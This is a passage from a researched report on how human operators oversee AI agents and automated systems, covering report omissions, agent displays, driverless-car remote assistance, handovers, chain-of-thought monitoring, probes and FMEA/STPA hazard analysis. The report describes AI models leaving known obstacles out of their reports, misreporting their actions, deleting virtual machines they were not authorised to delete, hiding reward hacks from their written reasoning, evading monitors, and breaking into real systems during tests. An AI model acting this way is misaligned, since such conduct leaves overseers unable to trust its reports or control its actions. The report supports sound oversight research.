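| "Backup file present, 40 gigabytes" | A file of that size exists |
| "Test restore succeeded" | The backup worked when someone tried it |

An engineer in a hurry could read all four as "the database is safe", but only the last gives good reason to delete anything. A designer can prevent the confusion by measuring the result directly or, if that is impossible, by labelling the message as a command. The measurement should also come from a source other than the agent. If the agent writes the file size into its own summary, the engineer still depends on the agent to report it correctly.

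### What agents leave out of their reports

AI agents usually report their work in prose, which can mislead an operator in more ways than a light can. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that misrepresent the output of their tools and write reports that conceal failures. Many agents also consist of several AI models, with one planning, another acting and a third evaluating, and information can be lost between them before anyone sees a result. If each of four successive links passes on a detail 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, the detail reaches the operator only about 66% of the time.

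OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out of their reports obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". An operator who is never told about the missing file is equally uninformed whether or not the model meant to deceive.

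The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, which calls these "known obstacles", so the models had the information and didn't pass it on. Failing to report a known problem is easier to fix than failing to notice it, which may explain why instructions helped. The card also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, so its reports in ordinary work could be less complete than its reports in tests.

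OpenAI had already held back one model partly because of how it reported its own actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes tests in which the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users.

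When an agent leaves an obstacle out of a report, the engineer misses that fact and can put less trust in every report that mentions no obstacle. Suppose the agent meets a serious obstacle in 20 of 100 jobs. If it leaves out one obstacle in ten, the engineer gets 82 reports that mention no obstacle, and two of them are wrong. If it leaves out half, the engineer gets 90 such reports, ten of them wrong, and cannot tell which ten without checking all 90.

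A company could require the agent to fill in an obstacles field in every report, even if the answer is "none". An explicit answer is less ambiguous than an omission, and software can check it against the log. If the log shows that a file failed to open but the agent entered "none", the company can send the report back before a person relies on it.

### Showing people what an agent did

A complete report is of little use if the operator cannot find the important part. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies of this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. The agent shows its user a plan, a written account of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

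In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave the agent alone and come back to it. The first task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one of nine completed attempts went wrong. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed that it had added three items, but the cart in the browser held only two. As at Three Mile Island, the display showed an action that had not happened, although here the correct information was visible elsewhere on the screen.

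The other tasks went worse. Five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the section they were in. In the third task, people working with the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and they got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts. In six of those, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

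These errors are hard to catch because the results look plausible. A guessed price looks like any other price, and a list with a missing recipe still looks complete. Participants also found the agent's account long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

The second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They correctly assessed wrong answers in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants spent nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared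 with six and a half with the others.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly, and the flowchart showed the sequence more clearly than the details. But people who saw only requirements and assumptions felt lost without the sequence.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the ordinary display and half with the new one. The published averages imply these counts:

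| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

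The new interface helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but they didn't find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more correct answers. The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but with the new interface this difference disappeared, so an organisation could no longer use a reviewer's doubts to decide when to ask for a second look.

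Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the rows of green check marks beside completed requirements may have raised people's confidence. The researchers prepared these marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a green mark. A designer could keep the layout but reserve the green mark for requirements that something other than the agent has verified.

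Twelve people are too few to establish the size of any of these effects, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, so reviewers like them may catch fewer errors at work than the 13 out of 24 caught here.

### Instructions that arrive changed

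Messages to the machine can go wrong even when the operator's words are precise. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes a case from OpenAI's documentation of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorised it to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server). The model could not find those names where it looked, and substituted other virtual machines. It needed new permission to do this, because the user had authorised it to delete only the three named.

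A wrong name should make a deletion fail harmlessly, as it does when a person types the command. An agent that tries to be helpful may remove this protection by looking for a close match to delete instead. The system could restore it by checking the final command against the names the user approved and refusing to delete anything else.

Users can also miss an agent's questions. OpenAI says that in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. This saves the user many interruptions, but it also means that silence counts as permission for some decisions, and the model judges which ones. A user who never saw the question has not agreed to anything, so the final report should list any unanswered questions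 and the assumptions the agent made.

### Helping a driverless car from a distance

Remote assistance for driverless cars depends on messages in both directions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes its remote helpers as advisers. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it sends a helper a question and its camera views. The helper answers or suggests a path, and the car's software still controls the steering and brakes.

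In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped with its warning signals on, which legally requires other traffic to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car's software sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

The question allowed an answer of a single word, which left no room for "I can't see clearly". A system can also give such an answer too much weight. Suppose the car's sensors indicate an 80% chance that the signals are on, and the helper answers correctly 95% of the time. After the helper says no, there is still a 17% chance that they are on:

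> (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 = 17%

That risk is far too high near children. The car should need stronger evidence to drive on than to stay put, because a mistaken "no" could kill someone, while a mistaken "yes" only makes the passengers wait briefly. It could ask a second helper, or wait until its own sensors agree.

Even a correct answer can be out of date. If the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the helper takes three seconds to answer, and the reply takes another quarter of a second, the car acts on a view of the street that is 3.5 seconds old. A bus can switch on its signals in that time, so the car has to check that the scene still matches the one the helper saw.

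A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, shows how an incomplete message can mislead a whole organisation. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

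Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate the crash, published its account in January 2024. About three minutes after the crash, the car sent Cruise's remote assistance centre a 14-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. The dragging had ended before the car sent the video, so no remote assistant could have prevented the injury by watching it. Anyone who took the video for the whole event would have concluded that the car had simply braked and stopped.

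Cruise staff obtained a fuller video overnight and played it to regulators the next day. They relied on the video to "speak for itself" and did not point out the dragging, and the law firm found that internet connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Even with a good connection, playing the video without comment would have been a poor way to report the most serious fact about the accident. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

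### Handovers between people

Operators also depend on one another, especially at shift changes. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, a night crew had partly filled a unit with liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the crew's one-line logbook entry didn't record how much liquid was in the equipment. The day crew added more and overfilled a tower, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. A proper handover would have given them a reason to doubt the gauge.

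Hospitals have tested whether a fixed structure helps. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The programme trained junior doctors to cover five points when they handed over a patient: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, what remains to be done, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a restatement by the doctor taking over. It also included a written template, and senior doctors observed handovers and gave feedback. Across 10,740 admissions, the results were:

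| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after, so the improvement did not require longer conversations. The study had no control group, and other changes at the hospitals might have contributed. However, unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier. The hospitals introduced the five points together with the rest of the programme, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the five points alone.

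The same structure would suit engineers who take turns watching an AI agent. The outgoing engineer could say how serious the current problems are, what the agent is doing, which of its questions are unanswered, and what to do if a particular job fails. The incoming engineer would then repeat the main points, so either of them could catch a misunderstanding while the outgoing engineer is still there to correct it.

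Operators' reports also have to reach the developers who can change the system. A developer then has to recognise a pattern in scattered reports, which Anthropic struggled to do when its users' complaints conflicted, and tell every other operator about it. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also cut back the emergency water supply too early, but they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, running at low power, was undamaged. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to give operators clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency water on. The company still had not sent those instructions when the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

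## Can the operator see why the AI acts as it does?

Even a complete and accurate report of what an AI system did may leave its operator unable to predict what it will do next. Suppose the server agent deletes a folder. The log shows the same command whether the agent first confirmed that a backup exists or deleted the folder because its name contained the word "old". The engineer can let the agent carry on in the first case, but in the second the next deletion could be a disaster.

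Control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and processes, has an exact concept for this problem called observability, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. A system is observable if someone who knows its rules and inputs can work out its internal state from its outputs over a limited time.

The state of a trolley rolling along a track at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position and its speed. A position sensor is enough to find both, because the difference between two readings a second apart gives the speed. A speedometer gives only the speed. Its reading is the same wherever the trolley is, so taking more readings would not reveal the position.

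For simple (linear) systems, engineers can check observability before they build anything. They write the rules as:

> next state = A × state  
> output = C × state

Here A and C are tables of numbers. If the state consists of *n* numbers, the system is observable when the rows of C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ include *n* independent rows. For the trolley, the position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. The speedometer gives (0, 1) twice, so the trolley is not observable from its speed alone.

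Nobody can run this test on a modern language model because it has far too many interacting internal values. But the principle still applies. If two agents produce the same outputs for different reasons, the operator can't tell them apart by watching those outputs for longer. The operator needs either a new input that makes the agents behave differently or another sensor.

### Faults that only the right test exposes

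Finding the right input is harder than it sounds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a "silent" defect that passed the check in two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

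In one task, the code had to total a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example can't reveal the fault, because the account in it has no refunds. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would, because the code would return a balance of $50 instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

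| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop came when they chose what to examine. Nearly everyone checked something, but often only by rerunning an old example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five cases, participants produced output that showed the fault but did not realise what it meant.

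Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The successful attempts also included more time without typing, possibly because people were reading and thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably indicate success, so a company could not use sensors alone to tell whether its operators were checking properly.

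Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

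These were small exercises with planted defects, and some participants said the stakes felt low. The share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. The study is more useful for showing where checking fails than for predicting how many faults a professional would miss.

### Explanations written for the user

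A designer can try to help the operator understand the system's decisions by having the system explain them. A tool that reads scans may highlight the region that most influenced its output, and an AI agent may write a paragraph about why it took an action. An operator can read these explanations in seconds or minutes without knowing how the model works. But a separate process often produces them after the decision, and they can be plausible but false.

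Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot with a module that explained its failures. For example, the robot reported that it could not move its arm to an object because the object was too far away. The explanations were accurate about 90% of the time, and inexperienced users became better at correcting the robot's failures.

Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than a bare notice that something has failed. SPAR-H similarly penalises a misleading display as heavily as a missing one. Suppose an engineer takes 10 minutes to diagnose a fault from an error message alone. A correct explanation cuts this to 2 minutes, but a wrong one leads the engineer to investigate the wrong cause and raises it to 30. If nine explanations in ten are correct, the average falls to 4.8 minutes. But if the fault must be diagnosed within 12 minutes, the engineer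 always finishes in time with the error message alone and is too late in one case out of ten with the explanations.

The risk is smaller if the explanation can be wrong only in minor ways, as with the robot, whose module confused only closely related causes. It is also smaller if the operator knows when to doubt the explanation. Williams and Yampolskiy expect plausible but false explanations from AI partly because people produce them too. In experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres could no longer share information, the left hemisphere confidently gave incorrect reasons for actions that the right hemisphere had controlled.

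### Whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers had tested explanations extensively before AI agents became common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

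People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to either result, nor did showing how confident the AI was. The experiments varied widely, so explanations could have helped in some settings and harmed in others without a significant average effect.

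Who was better to begin with mattered much more. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
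| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse such results by sorting cases according to whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. If the person and the AI each reach an answer and the final decision differs from the AI's only when they disagree, the pair beats the AI alone when:

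> wrong AI answers that the person corrects > right AI answers that the person overrules

This becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases:

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers overruled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but the more accurate AI makes too few mistakes for the corrections to outweigh the needless interventions. In practice, people may also intervene less. Campagner and colleagues analyzed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less willing to correct it.

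The reviewer in the second row can still be well worth having if a missed mistake costs far more than a needless pause.

Explanations may also work better when people learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Explanations were associated with pairs that outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when participants received feedback on outcomes, but with pairs that did not when they received none. Because this comparison is between different studies, something other than feedback could explain the difference, and the paper recommends experiments that vary feedback directly.

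The coding study fits this pattern, though it did not test explanations. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised more defects without checking more often. Some may simply have realised that the tasks contained traps.

Operators who watch for rare faults get little feedback on whether their decisions were right. If an engineer wrongly approves a change and the damage appears a month later, nobody may connect the two. An explanation could then make the engineer more confident without improving the decision, as happened with the agent display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

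### Reading the chain of thought

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model uses this text in its work, much as a person uses notes in a long calculation, which makes it different from an explanation written afterwards. If the server agent's reasoning includes "the folder is called old, so it is probably safe to delete", the engineer can see the mistake before the agent deletes the folder.

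Reading the agent's reasoning takes no special training, but it takes time. The agent makes a change every ten seconds. If it writes 300 words before each change, an engineer reading 240 words a minute would need 75 seconds to read them, so keeping up would take seven or eight people. Companies therefore use software to read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages for a person.

The operator may not get the full text either. In 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with a summary. According to eju.tv's *¿Por qué Google nos oculta el pensamiento de su IA?* (2025), developers complained that they now had to debug without the raw reasoning, which had often led them straight to the source of an error. A Google product manager called the change purely cosmetic and did not rule out a developer mode that would restore the raw text. The change may well have had no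 effect on the model's performance, but an operator who reads a summary has to trust that it represents the reasoning accurately.

Even the full text of a model's reasoning can be incomplete, and training can make it less complete. AI companies train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn to earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google found that in one training run, a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

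Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

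Suppose the model took a shortcut in 100 of every 1,000 tasks at the start, that this number rose by 26%, and that the reasoning never mentions a shortcut when there isn't one. A person who reads all the reasoning would then find:

| Per 1,000 tasks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the reasoning doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Tasks whose reasoning mentions no shortcut | 911 | 920 |
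| Chance that such a task contains one anyway | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The number of clean-looking tasks hardly changes, but the chance that one of them hides a shortcut quadruples. An operator who tracked only how often suspicious words appeared would conclude that the model had improved.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it to build any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

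Reasoning that conceals nothing can also mislead a reader. In 2026, Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic's first analysis pointed to "motivated reasoning", a tendency to interpret conflicting evidence to fit an initial hypothesis. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, and in some cases a real website had the same name as the fictional target. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have found a coherent argument for a false belief, and would have had to check the network connection to discover the error.

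### How far to trust the written reasoning

Those who favour relying on the chain of thought can cite Google's report, which describes monitoring it as one of the company's most effective techniques, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's new model can often evade such a monitor when it has an incentive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. If that trade-off persists, written reasoning should be most informative on difficult work, where a model needs it most. Even at the end of the flawed training run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

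Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes experiments with prompts that contained a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The researchers rewarded models for giving the hinted answer even when it was wrong. Ordinary models learned to follow the hints and usually justified the answer without mentioning them. Models first trained to acknowledge such hints also followed them, but almost always said so.

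That result held for hints the researchers had left out of training. But every case involved a hint in the prompt, which is easier to anticipate than the shortcuts an agent might find in a company's servers. The method also does not remove the shortcut, so someone still has to read the admission and act on it in time.

Sceptics can reply that nobody knows how long the chain of thought will remain informative. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, but thezvi argues that monitoring is getting harder anyway, possibly because of indirect pressure during training. Tests may also arrive late. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

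The two sides disagree mostly about what an operator may conclude when the agent's reasoning contains nothing suspicious. If the agent writes that it plans to delete a folder without checking for a backup, the operator has a good reason to stop it, even if the reasoning leaves other things out. The operator learns much less from reasoning that raises no suspicion, and should still test the backup.

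### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out from a model's internal workings why it behaves as it does. They don't depend on what the model writes. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, at each step. The simplest widely used tool is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of these numbers:

> score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

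The *a*'s are activations and the *w*'s are weights. To build a probe for deception, for example, researchers record activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, then choose the weights that best separate the two groups. When the model is in use, a score above some threshold triggers an alarm.

In control theory terms, a probe is an extra sensor, like a position sensor added to the trolley that had only a speedometer. Running it takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, and the probe can produce a score before the AI acts. Building and validating a probe requires specialists and labelled examples.

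A probe detects only the patterns it learned from those examples. It may confuse deception with something that accompanied it in the examples, such as a certain writing style. It may also miss an agent's honest mistakes. Code that ignores refunds, for example, probably involves no deception, so a deception probe may not flag it.

Other tools are designed to show more of the process, by breaking the AI's internal activity into recognisable concepts or tracing how one part of the computation affects another. Interpreting the results for a single short prompt can take researchers hours. That is acceptable in a study or an audit before release, but too slow for an engineer who has three minutes before the last copy of a file is deleted.

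Some of these instruments now work while a model is in use. Google's safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon include what it calls introspection probes, alongside classifiers and monitors of the chain of thought, according to thezvi, who adds that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. The other live systems that the companies have described rely on reasoning and behaviour:

| System | What it examines | What happens when it detects a problem |
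|---|---|---|
| Google's agent monitors | Reasoning and actions | Google's own response team gets an alert |
| OpenAI's misalignment monitoring | Reasoning and actions | It can stop the conversation or alert the developer |
| Anthropic's classifier for test environments | Attempts to break out or reach the internet | It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and notifies a person |

These systems give somebody a reason to intervene, but that person often works for the AI company. A customer's engineer watching an agent gets an alert at best, and none of the three systems in the table bases its alert on the model's internal activity.

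A probe's score would mainly help that engineer decide when to look. Suppose the server agent's score jumps just before a deletion. The engineer knows only that the agent's internal activity resembles examples that someone labelled as dangerous. If pausing would cause little disruption, that is reason enough to pause the agent, or to let software do so automatically. But to find out which file is at risk and whether to reverse the previous change, the engineer would still have to read the agent's commands and reasoning and check the backup.

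## What can an operator do about a failure that nobody listed?

Alarms, written procedures and probes cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Safety engineers therefore list as many failures as they can before a system goes into use. AI agents also fail in ways nobody listed, and the operator then has to act without a prepared response.

### Listing what can break

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, works upwards from the parts of a system. The analyst lists what each part should do, the ways it could fail, and the cause and effect of each failure. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual scoring, in which the analyst rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number".

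Suppose a company applies FMEA to one step in the server agent's work, the deletion of obsolete files. With invented ratings, part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Leaves obsolete files in place | The disk slowly fills | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Agent | Classes live files as obsolete | Recent work is lost | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
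| Backup program | Writes an unreadable copy | There is nothing to restore | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Alarm | Does not sound | The engineer responds too late | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

The priority number is only a rough guide to what to fix first. A catastrophe rated 10, 1 and 3 would get the same 30 as the slowly filling disk. FMEA also rates each failure separately. An unreadable backup does no harm until someone needs it, so the worst case here is a combination of failures from two rows.

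Chemical engineers often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) instead. A team goes through a design section by section and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "early" and "other than" to what should happen in each. For the deletion step, "more" might mean that the agent also deletes the parent folder, "early" that it deletes a folder before the backup has finished, and "other than" that it deletes the right folder on the wrong server.

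### Unsafe commands from working parts

Leveson's method for finding out what operators need to know is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts from the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. The next step is to ask when each command would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which apply to the engineer's commands as well as the agent's:

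| The command is | Agent: "delete this folder" | Engineer: "pause the agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The disk fills and the database stops | The agent keeps deleting live files |
| Given when it does harm | The folder holds the only copy | The agent is halfway through moving a database, and neither copy is complete |
| Early, late or out of order | The backup has not finished | The last copy is already gone |
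| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A program treats the half-deleted folder as complete | The service stays down because nobody restarts the agent |

The FMEA worksheet mentions the engineer only as someone who might respond too late. An analyst could add a row for the engineer, but nothing in FMEA leads the analyst to ask when pausing quickly and correctly would cause damage.

The analyst then looks for situations that could lead to each unsafe command. Suppose the agent may delete a folder only if a backup exists. Every night, the backup program deletes backed-up files that are no longer on the server. At noon the agent finds a backup and deletes the folder, and at midnight the backup program deletes the backup copy. Both programs have done what their designers specified, so an analyst looking for broken parts could easily miss the problem.

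The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several real examples of such accidents. In one, the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent and their sensors produced false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software treated the signals as evidence of a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Google has used STPA on its servers. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, two Google engineers, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, describe a program that reduces a service's computing quota when the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received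 a notice that it was pending. The change then took effect and caused a significant outage.

Several weeks were available, which would have been plenty if anyone had known about the change. In STPA, such a period is a hazard state, a condition that will lead to a loss if circumstances become bad enough. Falzone and Sloss report that Google has used STPA to find hundreds of dangerous scenarios, and that each analysis takes some weeks of an engineer's time.

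Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a more even result for a car's collision avoidance system. STPA found 22 hazards, 11 of which FMEA missed, and FMEA found 21, eight of which STPA missed. A company that can afford both analyses should probably do both.

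Neither analysis found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involved too little human input. The omission is still surprising, since the system warns the driver first and brakes by itself only if the driver doesn't respond. Using STPA evidently doesn't guarantee that analysts will think about the operator, but it can help. When Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to an image generator, only STPA led them to identify the possibility that one team would send its safety requirements to another too late.

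### Tracing a failure through the person

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, start from the points where information passes between a person and a machine. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the person's and the machine's activities side by side, as two cycles of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point where information crosses from one to the other.
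3. Apply a general list of failures to each crossing.
4. Adapt those failures to the job in question.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the third step, they use sets of questions that they call lenses. One covers the machine's output, including whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the result. Another covers whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it.

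The example is an invented air traffic control system, inspired by a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it earlier. When an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, an AI recommends a place for it in the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan.

Suppose the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. Larwood and colleagues trace this failure forward to its effects and back to its causes. The controller may accept the recommendation without understanding it, or may ignore it and, after several such experiences, stop reading recommendations at all. The cause may be that the data lie at the edge of what the AI was designed for, or that the recommended sequence keeps changing in response to tiny changes in the data. The designer could fix the second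 cause by keeping the current sequence unless a new one is clearly better. The airport could also watch for controllers who accept unusually many or few recommendations.

An analyst using FMEA might stop at "recommendation unclear" and rate the harm to one landing. Tracing the failure through the controller shows that it could also affect how the controller treats later recommendations that are clear. But Larwood and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real system, and an analyst can ask only the questions somebody has thought to include.

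### Why the lists stay incomplete

Several research groups have listed the ways AI agents fail. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists ten failure modes, including ending a task too early and repeating a step in a loop. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen, and *Aegis* (2025) bases its categories on 142 failed runs. These lists give developers a common vocabulary, but an operator may not know what to check from a label alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, whose underlying faults ranged from invented facts to a garbled task description.

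The same study came across a failure that the standard labels don't cover. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The original annotators had blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs. *BenchTrace* (2026) lets annotators who find an unlisted failure propose a new type for review.

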